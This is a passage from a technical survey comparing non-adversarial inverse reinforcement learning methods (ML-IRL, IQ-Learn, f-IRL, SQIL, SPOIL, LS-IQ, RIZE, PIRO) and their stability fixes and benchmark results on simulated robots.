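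On a finite dataset, step 4 follows the minimax gradient because it doesn't correct for chance in the expert's recorded transitions. If the dynamics are random, ML-IRL therefore doesn't quite maximise the likelihood of the recorded actions. Zhang and colleagues equate the two objectives for finite data too, but Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's result implies that this requires deterministic dynamics.

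ML-IRL's loop looks much like AIRL's, since both raise the reward on expert data, lower it on the learner's data, and then improve the policy. The difference is in the weights. Differentiating AIRL's classification objective gives this direction for f:

E_ρE[(1 − D)∇f] − E_ρπ[D∇f]

ML-IRL's reward gradient has the same two averages as AIRL's, but without the factors 1 − D and D. If AIRL's discriminator outputs 0.95 on expert data and 0.05 on the learner's, both factors are 0.05, so AIRL's gradient is a twentieth the size of ML-IRL's. ML-IRL's reward can therefore keep improving when the two data sets are easy to tell apart.

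### How IQ-Learn, f-IRL and SQIL relate to the likelihood

Without a penalty, IQ-Learn's objective is the right side of the likelihood identity, with the reward written in terms of Q. It therefore equals

E_ρE[Q(s,a) − V(s)] = E_ρE[log π(a|s)]

This is exactly the log-likelihood, and it no longer depends on the discount factor or the dynamics. If any Q-function is allowed, IQ-Learn without a penalty is behavioural cloning. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove more generally that, for any class of policies, cloning within the class is equivalent to minimax IRL with the policies' log-probabilities as the possible rewards, even on finite data. IRL therefore differs from cloning by restricting or penalising the reward. The penalty brings the dynamics back into the objective in IQ-Learn, and the limits of the reward network do so in ML-IRL, especially if the reward depends only on the state.

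f-IRL under forward KL is close to maximum likelihood but has a different objective. Maximum likelihood minimises the forward KL divergence between whole trajectories, while f-IRL minimises it between state marginals. The two coincide in the earlier two-state example, but not in general. In the example of an expert that always moves clockwise around a circle, a learner that moves in either direction with equal probability can match the state marginal perfectly. The divergence between trajectories is still log 2 ≈ 0.69 per step.

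With state rewards, the two methods can still reach the same solution. If each state has its own adjustable reward, the likelihood gradient for a state is proportional to how much more often the expert visits it than the learner does. The gradient is zero everywhere exactly when the state marginals match, and so is f-IRL's divergence. This comparison assumes that both methods weight time steps equally. Zeng and colleagues show that with state rewards, maximising the likelihood amounts to closing the gap between the learner's and the expert's soft values, so ML-IRL doesn't need the expert's actions either. It can't teach the learner to move clockwise, for the same reason that f-IRL can't. If no available reward matches the marginals exactly, the two methods may produce different approximate matches.

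SQIL isn't a maximum-likelihood method because it has only part of the likelihood objective. Its squared errors raise the implied reward of the expert's actions and penalise large rewards everywhere. But the likelihood also subtracts the soft value of the starting states, and Reddy and colleagues dropped that term when they derived SQIL from regularised cloning.

### What remains when the policy needs its own network

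With discrete actions, IQ-Learn's policy is always the exact best response to the current Q-function, so training only has to update the Q-function. With continuous actions, an actor network only approximates this response, and training alternates between updating the actor and the critic.

Garg and colleagues argue that this alternation still isn't adversarial. For a fixed Q, the soft actor-critic update raises the policy's soft value V^π, which always moves the actor towards the best response, exp(Q)/Z. An adversarial update changes the actor to reduce the objective J(π,Q). The two updates agree only while φ, the function that applies the reward penalty, is increasing.

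With φ(x) = x − x²/4, the two actor updates disagree when the implied reward Q − γV^π(s') is above 2, where the slope of φ is negative. Raising V^π(s') lowers the implied reward. At a reward of 1 the slope is 0.5, so raising V^π(s') reduces J, and both updates improve the actor. At a reward of 3 the slope is −0.5, so an actor that tries to reduce J through this term would lower V^π(s') and move away from exp(Q)/Z.

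Garg and colleagues make this criticism of ValueDICE, which minimises the reverse KL divergence and trains its actor adversarially. They also criticise its objective for containing the log of an average, because estimating that log from a small batch introduces bias. For example, if a quantity is equally likely to be 1 or 3, the log of its average is log 2 ≈ 0.69, but estimates from single samples average only 0.55. Their own form of the reverse KL avoids the log, so its gradient estimates are unbiased. O-NAIL, another successor to ValueDICE, keeps the reverse KL but replaces the adversarial actor update with a soft actor-critic one. Garg and colleagues describe it as similar to their own continuous method.

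According to Garg and colleagues, soft actor-critic updates are guaranteed to reach the solution "with sufficient steps". But their argument concerns the direction of the actor's updates for a fixed Q, and in practice the critic changes too. If the actor lags behind, the critic's gradient can have the wrong sign. In the example with one state, two actions and no penalty, suppose the expert chooses a 90% of the time, the current Q-function implies 95%, and the actor is still at 80%. The exact gradient for Q(a) is 0.9 − 0.95 = −0.05, which would lower Q(a). The critic computes its gradient from the actor instead, gets 0.9 − 0.8 = +0.1, and raises Q(a) further. The actor then follows Q past the expert's frequency, and the two can overshoot in turn, much as players do in an adversarial game. Updating the actor faster reduces this lag.

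f-IRL's reward and policy also alternate. When f-IRL uses a discriminator, the output only supplies the density ratio u for the reward's gradient, and the policy never receives it as a reward. Some of the adversary's weaknesses carry over even so. Suppose the discriminator separates learner states from expert states almost perfectly. Every learner state then has u close to zero, and under forward KL the estimated gradient from the learner's trajectories almost vanishes. Ni and colleagues' remedy of mixing in expert trajectories helps here too, because u is large on those.

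SQIL trains no adversary, but the feedback between policy and reward remains, because the effective reward for a behaviour falls as the agent repeats it.

### SPOIL: keeping the game and changing the moves

Moulin and colleagues object to IQ-Learn's central step of solving for the policy and then optimising over Q alone. They show that without entropy or a reward penalty, the resulting function of Q can be highly non-smooth.

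In the one-state example, let d = Q(a) − Q(b). Without entropy, the best response puts all its probability on the action with the higher Q-value, so the objective is 0.9d when d is negative and −0.1d when d is positive. Its maximum is a sharp corner at d = 0, where the Q-values are equal and don't determine which action to choose.

Entropy smooths this corner. With an entropy weight of 1, the maximum moves to d = log 9 ≈ 2.20, where exp(Q)/Z matches the expert. But Garg and colleagues used weights of at most 0.01. At 0.01, the maximum is at d ≈ 0.022 and the curve bends 100 times as sharply as with a weight of 1, so gradient steps easily overshoot the maximum. The objection therefore partly applies to IQ-Learn as people use it, even though the formal argument leaves out entropy.

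In SPOIL, the critic instead chooses the Q-function that maximises the gap between the Q-values of the expert's actions and the policy's. If Q is the policy's own Q-function under the true reward, this gap equals the expert's return minus the policy's. The true reward is unknown, but the largest gap is an upper bound on the policy's shortfall, provided the class of Q-functions contains the true one. The policy then takes a small step:

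π_new(a|s) ∝ π_old(a|s) exp(ηQ(s,a))

where η is a learning rate. After K rounds, SPOIL returns the policy from a randomly chosen round.

In the one-state example, the gap is (0.9 − π(a))d. If π(a) is below 0.9, the critic sets d to the largest positive value allowed, and the policy shifts towards a. If π(a) is above 0.9, the critic sets d to the largest negative value allowed, and the policy shifts away from a. The Q-function keeps jumping between these extremes, while π(a) stays near 0.9 if η is small. In IQ-Learn the roles are reversed, so the policy responds fully and the Q-function changes gradually.

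SPOIL's guarantee holds however complicated the expert is, and an experiment supports it. In a random environment with 500 states, 1,000 actions and seven features, SPOIL imitated a simple expert and a neural-network expert about equally well, while behavioural cloning did much worse on the neural-network expert. Moulin and colleagues note that cloning should do better when the environment is more complex than the expert.

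The bound on the number of rounds is loose. With two actions and γ = 0.9, it guarantees an expected shortfall below half of the maximum return only after about 13,900 rounds. The neural-network version also departs from the theory by replacing the critic's full maximisation with one gradient step. On CartPole, Acrobot and Lunar Lander, it performed about as well as IQ-Learn, so those tests show no practical disadvantage from the non-smooth objective.

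SPOIL's critic is an adversary in the full sense, since it is trained to find the Q-function that makes the policy look worst. But SPOIL has a stronger guarantee than neural-network IQ-Learn. AdVIL, an earlier method by Swamy and colleagues, plays the same game with simultaneous gradient steps. SPOIL's guarantee doesn't carry over to AdVIL because the proof requires the critic to respond fully and the policy to change slowly.

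### A precise sense of "non-adversarial"

A useful definition is that a method is non-adversarial if it learns its reward or Q-function by optimising one fixed objective, evaluated at the best policy for that function. Policy training then serves only to compute or approximate that policy. The table applies this definition.

| Method | What the reward or Q update improves | How the policy responds | Non-adversarial? |
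|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL | Classification of expert and learner data | A reinforcement learning step | No |
| ML-IRL | Likelihood of the expert's actions | One improvement step per reward update | If the policy keeps up |
| IQ-Learn, discrete actions | Likelihood minus a reward penalty | Exact formula | Yes |
| IQ-Learn, continuous actions | The same, estimated with the actor | Steps towards exp(Q)/Z | If the actor keeps up |
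| f-IRL | Match between state marginals | Ten episodes of training | If the policy keeps up and the density ratio is accurate |
| SQIL | Fit to fixed labels on changing data | Follows exp(Q) | No opponent, but no fixed objective either |
| SPOIL | Gap between the expert and the current policy | Small steps | No |

By this definition, only IQ-Learn with discrete actions removes the minimax game completely, by solving one side with a formula.

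## Why can training still become unstable, and which repairs work?

Training can still become unstable without an adversary. A learned reward can grow without limit, and training code can assign the wrong value to the end of an episode. The Q-function can also drift far from any return the agent could achieve, as it can in ordinary reinforcement learning. Methods with an explicit reward can change it too much in one step, which is the failure most like those in adversarial training.

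### Rewards without a lower limit

IQ-Learn's χ² penalty applies only to the expert's data. With the standard weight, the optimal reward is 2(1 − ρ_π/ρ_E), which can't exceed 2 but has no lower limit. If a state-action pair makes up 1% of the learner's data and 0.01% of the expert's, its reward is 2(1 − 100) = −198, enough to cancel 99 steps at the maximum reward. If the expert never visits the pair, its optimal reward is negative infinity.

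Other penalties don't necessarily help. The Wasserstein version of IQ-Learn was also hard to stabilise, although Garg and colleagues note that adding the χ² penalty makes training more stable.

For continuous actions, they penalised squared rewards on the learner's data as well as the expert's. Al-Hafez and colleagues worked out what this changes and built a new method on the result, LS-IQ (least squares inverse Q-learning). If c is the weight of the penalty, split equally between the two data sets, each pair contributes

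ρ_E (r − (c/2) r²) − ρ_π (r + (c/2) r²)

Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives the best reward:

r = (ρ_E − ρ_π) / (c (ρ_E + ρ_π))

This reward always lies between −1/c and 1/c. At c = 0.5 the limits are −2 and 2, and the pair that had a reward of −198 now has −1.96. The learner minimises the χ² divergence between the expert and an equal mixture of expert and learner. This divergence is bounded because each pair is at least half as frequent in the mixture as in the expert's behaviour.

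Completing the square shows how LS-IQ relates to SQIL. Up to a constant, each pair's contribution equals

−(c/2) [ρ_E (r − 1/c)² + ρ_π (r + 1/c)²]

Since r is the implied reward Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')], maximising this objective means minimising squared soft Bellman errors, with a label of 1/c for expert transitions and −1/c for the learner's. SQIL uses the same loss with labels of 1 and 0. The derivation can't produce SQIL's labels, because the learner's label is negative however one divides the penalty between the two data sets.

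LS-IQ's best reward is also a rescaled version of SQIL's effective reward, D = ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π). At c = 0.5 it equals 4D − 2. The factor of four weights the reward more heavily relative to entropy, which brings the learner closer to the expert. In the one-step task where the expert chooses the first action with probability 0.73, the learner settles at 0.55 with SQIL and at about 0.62 with labels of 2 and −2.

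Because the penalty on the learner's data depends on the policy, the exact solution for the policy maximises r + (c/2)r² plus entropy, instead of r plus entropy. IQ-Learn ignores the extra term, while one version of LS-IQ trains a separate network to estimate it. Al-Hafez and colleagues found that this network had little effect. One possible reason is that r + r²/4, the formula at c = 0.5, increases over the whole range from −2 to 2, so the extra term preserves the order of rewards.

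### What the end of an episode is worth

Subtracting 2 from every reward doesn't change which policy is best if episodes never end, because every policy loses the same amount. If episodes can end, policies with longer episodes lose more, which can change which policy is best.

Training code usually gives an absorbing state a value of zero. That is correct when the environment supplies the reward and gives none after the episode ends, but a learned reward has no natural zero. If the learned reward is always positive before the end, the agent loses future reward by ending the episode, so it learns to survive. If the reward is always negative, the agent learns to end the episode quickly. Either can happen regardless of what the demonstrations show. Among GAIL's reward formulas, one favors survival and another favors ending early, and these biases improved its scores on some tasks.

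IQ-Learn's code uses the same convention. Suppose a walking robot moves nothing like the expert, so it receives a reward of −2 at every step under LS-IQ's labels. At γ = 0.99, walking forever has a discounted return of −2/(1 − 0.99) = −200. Falling over ends the episode with a return of −2, so the robot learns to fall.

LS-IQ corrects this by assuming that the label continues forever after the episode ends. The absorbing state has a value of 200 if the transition came from the expert and −200 if it came from the learner. A fall is now worth −2 + 0.99 × (−200) = −200, the same as walking badly forever. If the expert's episodes also end, as when a spacecraft lands, the Q-function averages targets of 200 and −200. Once the learner lands as often as the expert, the targets cancel, and landing is neither rewarded nor punished in itself.

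Al-Hafez and colleagues first tested the correction on a small navigation task. A point had to reach the middle of a room, and entering a forbidden area ended the episode. The expert never entered that area. The agent reached the goal consistently with the corrected value, but not with the usual convention.

An ablation on Humanoid with c = 0.5 switched off parts of LS-IQ one at a time. The table also covers clipping, which keeps Q-value targets between −200 and 200.

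| Version | Average Q-value of transitions that end an episode | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected endings and clipping | About −200 | Learned the task |
| Clipping only | −2 to −6 | Some runs failed |
| Neither | Distorted by exploding Q-values | Returns varied widely between runs |

In the failed runs that used only clipping, the average Q-value of ordinary transitions was close to or below that of transitions that ended the episode, meaning the agent had learned that falling was about as good as continuing.

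The same bias may explain IQ-Learn's uneven results. The original code can estimate the learner's return either by averaging the implied reward directly or by using the telescoped form based on starting states, and Garg and colleagues chose between them by environment. In tests by Al-Hafez and colleagues, the direct version did poorly on Hopper, Walker and a simulated Atlas robot, where falls often end episodes early, whereas episodes on Ant and Half-Cheetah almost always run to full length. Al-Hafez and colleagues suspect that the direct version penalises endings too little, and that the telescoped version suffers less because it treats every visited state as a starting state.

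The bias comes from a convention in the code, so it can occur with an adversary, as in GAIL, or without one, as in SQIL and IQ-Learn. The same kind of correction works in both cases.

### Q-values that drift

Q-learning sets the target for Q(s,a) to r + γV(s'), where V(s') is its own estimate of the next state's value. Because of this bootstrapping, an error in V(s') passes into Q(s,a), and from there into the values of earlier states.

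The loss does little to correct an error that all states share. If every Q-value rises by 100, the implied reward Q(s,a) − γV(s') rises by only 1 at γ = 0.99. Al-Hafez and colleagues point out that this is especially a problem in tasks such as running, where the expert repeats the same movement and never reaches an absorbing state whose value would set the scale.

A standard repair is to compute V(s') with a target network, a slowly updated copy of the Q-network, so that the targets don't shift with every gradient step. Garg and colleagues found that target networks stabilised IQ-Learn on simulated robots. A later method, RIZE, also uses a second Q-network and a slowly updated copy of the policy.

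With target clipping, LS-IQ restricts the target network's output to the range of possible discounted sums of rewards. If every reward lies between −2 and 2 and the discount factor is 0.99, that range is −200 to 200. These limits don't include entropy, so applying them strictly requires keeping entropy out of the Q-function. One version of LS-IQ therefore estimates entropy with a separate network.

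The Humanoid ablation helps separate the causes of instability. The version with neither repair had fixed labels and no discriminator, yet its Q-values exploded. Clipping prevented this, but some runs still failed until the handling of episode endings was corrected too. Exploding Q-values are a known risk of off-policy Q-learning even with the true reward, so removing the adversary can't be expected to prevent them. Removing it may make them matter more, since SQIL and IQ-Learn get both the reward and the policy from the Q-function.

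### Fixed targets for the expert's data

The most effective change in LS-IQ goes further and removes bootstrapping from the expert's data. If every expert step earned a reward of 2, every demonstrated state-action pair would have a Q-value of 200. LS-IQ therefore trains these Q-values directly towards 200, but still uses bootstrapped targets for the learner's own transitions.

The fixed target changes the original objective. Suppose the learner matches the expert perfectly and we ignore entropy. With bootstrapping on both data sets, the labels of 2 and −2 cancel, and Q is zero along the expert's path. With the fixed target, Q is the average of 200 and −2 + 0.99Q, so Q is about 196.

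The fixed target therefore keeps the expert's path attractive however well the agent imitates it. In SQIL, the reward for copying the expert decays as the agent improves, and the fixed target may work so well because it largely prevents this. Al-Hafez and colleagues justify it only by intuition, and they left to future work how large the bias is and why the target helps. One drawback is that all demonstrated actions end up with nearly the same Q-value, so the Q-function is a poor guide to which of them mattered most to the expert.

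LS-IQ also caps the entropy bonus in expert states at a running average of the highest entropy in the agent's own states. Al-Hafez and colleagues noticed that training the policy on a small set of demonstrations distorts this bonus, even in states the agent never visits.

In ablations on five simulated robots with five demonstrations each, the version with both fixed targets and the entropy cap did best. The cap mattered most on Humanoid, which needs a high entropy weight. These two practical shortcuts helped more than the separate networks for entropy and squared rewards, which make the policy update exact but had little effect on performance.

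LS-IQ can also learn from demonstrations without recorded actions. It trains an inverse dynamics model on the agent's own transitions to predict the action that leads from one state to the next, then uses the model to fill in the expert's missing actions. LS-IQ did about as well this way as with the real actions. IQ-Learn's direct version didn't converge in any environment without the expert's actions.

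### Learning the reward targets instead of fixing them

LS-IQ's two labels stay fixed during training, and the user has to tune them for each task through c. RIZE learns them. It replaces the penalty on squared rewards with

c [E_ρE (r − λ_E)² + E_ρπ (r − λ_π)²]

Here λ_E and λ_π are adjustable reward targets for the expert's and the learner's data. They start at 10 and 5, and each slowly moves toward the average implied reward on its own data. RIZE also trains its critic to predict the whole distribution of possible returns, although the policy uses only the mean.

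*RIZE* argues that the reward always ends up between the two targets. The proof considers the penalty alone, but the full objective also contains the difference between the expert's and the learner's rewards. With that included, the best reward is

r = (ρ_E λ_E + ρ_π λ_π)/(ρ_E + ρ_π) + (ρ_E − ρ_π)/(2c (ρ_E + ρ_π))

At c = 0.1, the value RIZE uses on most tasks, the second term can push the reward up to 5 beyond the targets.

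For a state-action pair that only the expert visits, the best reward is λ_E + 5, where λ_E is the expert's target. If the learner and expert have no pairs in common, the average reward on the expert's data is always 5 above this target, so the target keeps rising. The learner's target keeps falling for the same reason. Neither target can settle until the learner's behaviour overlaps with the expert's, so it is important to update the targets slowly early in training.

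The ablations on Ant, with three demonstrations, fit this account at least for the learner's target:

| Setting | Value in RIZE | Value tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate of the learner's target | 0.00001 | 0.001 | Unstable training |
| Learning rate of the expert's target | 0.0001 | 0.001 | Little harm |
| Penalty weight c | 0.1 | 0.6 | Too little learning |
| Entropy weight | 0.05 | 0.5 | Policy collapse |

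The starting value also mattered for the learner's target but not for the expert's. When RIZE kept only one adaptive target and set the other to zero, the agent didn't consistently reach the expert's level, and its performance declined over time. Keeping the expert's target worked better than keeping the learner's.

The result for entropy agrees with Garg and colleagues' finding that IQ-Learn worked well with standard settings, except for the entropy weight, which needed tuning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an entropy bonus helps the agent explore. An agent learning from demonstrations needs to explore less, and a large bonus mostly pulls it away from the expert's behavior.

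*RIZE* compares its method with SQIL, IQ-Learn and LS-IQ on four simulated robots. Only RIZE reached the expert's level on Humanoid, and it did so with as few as three demonstrations. IQ-Learn was competitive on the other robots. These results are good evidence that RIZE can perform well, but weaker evidence that it is stable, because the main comparison shows only the best quarter of each method's returns. The ablations also don't test the distributional critic separately, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the adaptive targets.

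### Reward steps that are too large

ML-IRL and f-IRL keep the reward in its own network, so it doesn't depend on a Q-function's scale. But each reward update is computed as if the policy will stay fixed, which is badly wrong when the update is large.

Suppose an expert in a one-step task with two actions chooses the first 90% of the time. If d is the first action's reward minus the second's, the average log-likelihood of the expert's actions is 0.9d − log(1 + e^d). This is −0.69 at d = 0 and peaks at −0.33 when d ≈ 2.2. An update that treats the policy as fixed at 50% uses 0.4d − 0.69 instead, which increases without limit as d grows. If the update moves d to 8, this approximation gives 2.51, but the true log-likelihood falls to −0.80.

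An adversarial reward update has the same problem when it widens the reward gap between the expert and the current policy without accounting for how the policy will change in response. Non-adversarial methods with explicit rewards avoid this problem only if their update steps are small enough.

*Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (TRRO and PIRO) tries to say how small. TRRO is the theoretical method and PIRO the practical one. Write J_E(r) for the expert's discounted reward under r, and J(π,r) for a policy's discounted reward plus entropy. If π_r is the best policy for r, the log-likelihood is

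ℓ(r) = J_E(r) − J(π_r, r)

Holding the policy at π_old, the best policy for the old reward, gives an approximation that is easier to compute:

S(r) = J_E(r) − J(π_old, r)

At the old reward, S and ℓ have the same value and the same gradient. Elsewhere S is too optimistic, because π_old can't do better under r than the best policy for r.

TRRO limits the size of this error. Let ε be the largest change in the reward of any state-action pair. The soft Q-values then change by at most ε/(1 − γ). This limits the change in the action probabilities, and therefore in the states the policy visits, its return and its entropy. As a result, S(r) exceeds ℓ(r) by at most Cε, where C depends on the discount factor, the number of actions and the largest possible reward.

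If TRRO picks the reward r_new that maximises S(r) − Cε, then

ℓ(r_new) ≥ S(r_new) − Cε ≥ S(r_old) = ℓ(r_old)

The second inequality holds because the old reward (ε = 0) was one of the options. The likelihood therefore never decreases, as long as each round finds the exact best policy for the current reward.

TRRO's guarantee is correct, but it doesn't ensure any progress because C is too large. For CartPole with γ = 0.9, C is about 111,374. Changing the reward by ε can raise S by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 20ε, while the penalty lowers the bound by 111,374ε, so the best choice is always to leave the reward unchanged. The same holds for every task, because C is at least 2/(1 − γ)², which is always greater than 2/(1 − γ). The paper notes that its bound can peak at the old reward and sets this case aside, but with this C it always peaks there.

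A penalty that grows with the square of the change would allow progress. In the one-step example, the approximation overestimates the true log-likelihood by at most d²/8. Maximising 0.4d − d²/8 gives d = 1.6, which raises the true log-likelihood from −0.69 to −0.34, close to its peak.

### From TRRO to PIRO

PIRO keeps the idea of limiting each reward change but gives up the guarantee. It departs from TRRO in four ways:

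- An adjustable weight μ replaces C. In the experiments, μ grew by a factor of 1.5 if the reward had changed too much and shrank by the same factor if it had changed too little.
- The penalty measures the change at sampled transitions, as the square root of the summed squares, instead of the largest change anywhere.
- Soft actor-critic updates replace the exact best policy.
- Gradient steps replace the full maximisation over rewards.

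In a test on CartPole, training with the adjustable weight ended with a return of 313.6, compared with 19.1 for the theoretical C. The average KL divergence from the expert during training was also lower with the adjustable weight, at 226.3 compared with 648.9. One would expect this result if the penalty overwhelms everything else under the theoretical C.

It is also unclear how much the penalty contributes in PIRO's main experiments, where PIRO scored highest on most tasks. The listed settings use one reward gradient step per round, starting from the old reward. At that point the penalty is at its minimum of zero, so it has no definite slope to guide the step. If the code follows the published algorithm, the update is essentially the same as ML-IRL's.

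In the sensitivity tests, varying the adjustment factors between 1 and 2, or the target for the size of the change between 0.1 and 1, made little difference. PIRO may be robust to these settings, or the penalty may have little effect. An experiment with μ fixed at zero would distinguish these explanations.

Even a reliable limit on reward changes would not keep the policy's own training stable. According to the paper, PIRO's stability also depends on a stable policy optimiser, particularly in complex environments. PIRO uses soft actor-critic as that optimiser, so its Q-values can still drift.

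## How well do these methods perform when compared under the same conditions?

Each method did well in the paper that introduced it. IQ-Learn reached more than 92% of the expert's return on five simulated robots, and SQIL roughly matched GAIL on two. But those papers used different experts and different versions of the older methods, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Other researchers have since rerun several of the methods on shared demonstrations, often with very different results.

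### f-IRL's comparison in 2020

Ni and colleagues tested f-IRL on four simulated robots in MuJoCo, using experts they had trained with soft actor-critic. The table gives each method's return as a fraction of the expert's when the method learns from one demonstrated trajectory. Each figure is an average over three runs that differ only in random seed.

| Method | Hopper | Walker | Half-Cheetah | Ant |
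|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AIRL | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| f-MAX, reverse KL | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| f-IRL, forward KL | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| f-IRL, reverse KL | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| f-IRL, Jensen-Shannon | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.77 |

f-IRL did far better than AIRL everywhere, but it clearly beat maximum entropy IRL only on Ant. Those two methods used the same kind of reward network and differed mainly in how they computed its gradient. Since they nearly tied on three of the four robots, f-IRL's gradient can't explain most of its lead over the adversarial methods.

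The amount of policy training is a more likely explanation. f-IRL trained its policy for ten episodes, up to 10,000 environment steps, before each reward update. AIRL and f-MAX updated the policy and the reward or discriminator equally often, so their policies had less time to adapt to each change.

Even the lead on Ant is uncertain. Forward-KL f-IRL scored 4,860 with a standard deviation of 303, and maximum entropy IRL scored 3,179 with a standard deviation of 2,721. One failed run could account for most of the gap, since two runs at 4,800 and a third at zero would give a mean of 3,200 and a standard deviation of about 2,770. If the reported standard deviations are across runs, the gap of about 1,680 has a standard error of about 1,580. With 16 demonstrations the gap nearly disappears, at 0.84 against 0.81.

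AIRL's scores are also hard to interpret. The original AIRL used TRPO, a policy optimiser that learns only from fresh data. For a fairer comparison, Ni and colleagues wrote a version that uses soft actor-critic. They tuned its learning rates and buffer sizes separately for each robot, but it learned only on Half-Cheetah. Two other groups they cite also had trouble getting AIRL to work. f-IRL needed much less tuning, since one set of hyperparameters worked on all four robots, apart from a larger reward network for Ant. f-MAX needed normalised states on three of the robots and unnormalised states on Half-Cheetah.

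### The same demonstrations five years later

*Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, the 2025 paper that introduced PIRO, made a larger comparison. It reused f-IRL's experts and again gave each method one trajectory. The table shows average returns over five runs for some of the methods. The first four are adversarial. One of them, HyPE (2024), trains its policy on a mixture of its own and the expert's data to avoid unnecessary exploration. The comparison didn't include SQIL.

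| Method | Hopper | Walker | Half-Cheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 3,536 | 4,158 | 1,299 | 997 | 508 |
| AIRL | 14 | 73 | 2,251 | 991 | 281 |
| DAC | 3,322 | −3 | 9,645 | 924 | 76 |
| HyPE | 2,594 | 1,479 | 6,473 | 2,801 | 718 |
| IQ-Learn | 3,425 | 3,023 | 3,826 | 3,590 | 1,848 |
| f-IRL | 362 | 244 | −1 | 980 | 470 |
| ML-IRL | 3,316 | 4,795 | 11,873 | 5,383 | 5,573 |
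| PIRO | 3,362 | 5,644 | 12,587 | 5,967 | 5,955 |
| Expert | 3,633 | 5,525 | 12,266 | 5,926 | 5,501 |

ML-IRL and PIRO came close to or exceeded the expert's return on every robot except Walker, where ML-IRL reached 87% of it. IQ-Learn reached 94% on Hopper but only 61% on Ant, 34% on Humanoid and 31% on Half-Cheetah. f-IRL never got above 17%.

Some of these scores are about what a robot would get by standing still. Ant gives a reward of 1 for every step the robot stays upright, so standing still for a full episode of 1,000 steps scores about 1,000. GAIL, AIRL, DAC and f-IRL all scored close to that. Half-Cheetah has no such bonus, so a motionless robot would score about 0, and f-IRL scored −1.

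### Why the scores differ from the originals

On Half-Cheetah, IQ-Learn was compared with a much stronger expert in the 2025 benchmark, which scored 12,266, than in its original evaluation, where the expert scored 5,098. But IQ-Learn's own score also fell, from 5,077 to 3,826. On Humanoid, where the two experts were of similar strength, its score fell from 5,227 to 1,848.

*RIZE* also reran IQ-Learn, under conditions closer to the original. It used the official code, its expert returns were almost the same as in the 2021 paper, and with ten demonstrations it kept the published hyperparameters. IQ-Learn still fell short of the expert on Humanoid, where the original paper had reported near-expert results from a single demonstration. Two separate groups have therefore failed to reproduce IQ-Learn's most impressive score.

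f-IRL's drop is harder to explain, because both tests used the same experts. Its forward-KL version had scored 4,860 on Ant and 11,556 on Half-Cheetah in 2020, compared with 980 and −1 in 2025. The benchmark kept each method's original hyperparameters but standardised the batch size and the number of training steps, and it used newer versions of the robots. Changes like these can hurt a method whose other settings were tuned for a different batch size or a longer run.

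The strong results of ML-IRL suggest a problem with the f-IRL rerun. Both methods alternate between training a policy with soft actor-critic and taking a small step on an explicit reward. The PIRO paper argues that ML-IRL and f-IRL with a KL divergence have equivalent objectives. That isn't true in general, but the two methods are close enough that one wouldn't expect ML-IRL to score 11,873 and f-IRL −1.

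Judging by the running times, the f-IRL rerun may have trained its policy much less in each round than ML-IRL did, which would undermine the assumption behind f-IRL's gradient. A round took 16 to 85 seconds for f-IRL, depending on the task, and 93 to 166 seconds for ML-IRL, although f-IRL should be slower because it also has to estimate a density ratio. Episodes that end early with a fall would shorten a round, but this can't explain the shorter rounds on Half-Cheetah, where episodes always run to full length.

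DAC's results are similarly inconsistent. It scored 4,108 on Walker in the 2021 tests by Garg and colleagues, but −3 here. When a method has worked elsewhere, a score near zero is better evidence about the set-up than about the method.

In nearly all of these comparisons, the people running the older methods were also proposing a new one. They knew their own method better and had more reason to tune it. This need not involve bad faith. Ni and colleagues put a lot of work into AIRL, but people usually notice bugs sooner in a method they have spent months on than in one they are running for comparison.

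### Other comparisons since 2025

Zhang and colleagues reran f-IRL and IQ-Learn from their public code, using f-IRL's expert data and three seeds. They describe IQ-Learn's training as unstable and suggest that an imprecise estimate of the soft Q-function may be the cause. They left AIRL out of their results because it kept performing poorly despite extensive tuning. At least two groups, including Ni and colleagues, have now failed to make AIRL work on these robots after serious effort, so its reputation for being difficult doesn't depend on one bad implementation.

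*IL-SOAR* (2025) tested how much performance depends on the policy optimiser. It left reward learning unchanged but replaced the usual critics with a set of four and used optimistic value estimates to encourage exploration. On Ant, Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, this consistently improved reverse-KL f-IRL and a version of ML-IRL that learns only from states. Better exploration also made ML-IRL with recorded actions more reliable, and it then outperformed GAIL and SQIL. These gains support the view that policy training limits f-IRL and ML-IRL at least as much as the reward gradient does.

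*Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) keeps AIRL's adversary and adds supervised learning from the expert's actions. On a set of standard control tasks and poker, it approached the expert's behaviour faster than plain AIRL and varied less during training. This suggests that part of AIRL's variance comes from a weak learning signal early in training, which supervision can strengthen. The comparison doesn't show how either version would perform against IQ-Learn or f-IRL.

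AIRL also did reasonably well in a test with real animals. The PIRO paper used twenty 12-minute videos of meerkats in a zoo. Each method had to predict an individual's next action from 25 options, given its zone and how many other meerkats were nearby. Because nobody knows a meerkat's true reward, the test compared how often real and simulated animals moved between zones. PIRO had the lowest error, but AIRL and IQ-Learn also had low errors. AIRL may avoid the difficulties it has with walking robots here because there are few actions and the states are simple.

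### The case for adversarial methods

The 2025 benchmark doesn't show that non-adversarial methods are better as a group. GAIL had the highest score of any method on Hopper and beat IQ-Learn on Walker. DAC and HyPE both beat IQ-Learn on Half-Cheetah by a wide margin. IQ-Learn outscored all the adversarial methods only on Ant and Humanoid. CSIL and P²IL, two other non-adversarial methods, scored below GAIL on all four robots they were tested on.

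Heavy policy training may be what sets ML-IRL and PIRO apart from the other methods. Their rounds were among the slowest in the benchmark, while AIRL's took 5 to 8 seconds. The work in a round varies by method, so these times don't measure total computation. They do show that methods can use different amounts of computation for the same number of training steps.

DAC and HyPE improve on GAIL mainly by changing how the policy is trained. DAC reuses old experience and learns a reward for the end of an episode, and HyPE trains on expert data. Orsini and colleagues note that papers rarely test the many design choices in adversarial imitation together, which makes it hard to tell which ones matter. An improvement over one version of GAIL therefore may not hold against adversarial methods in general.

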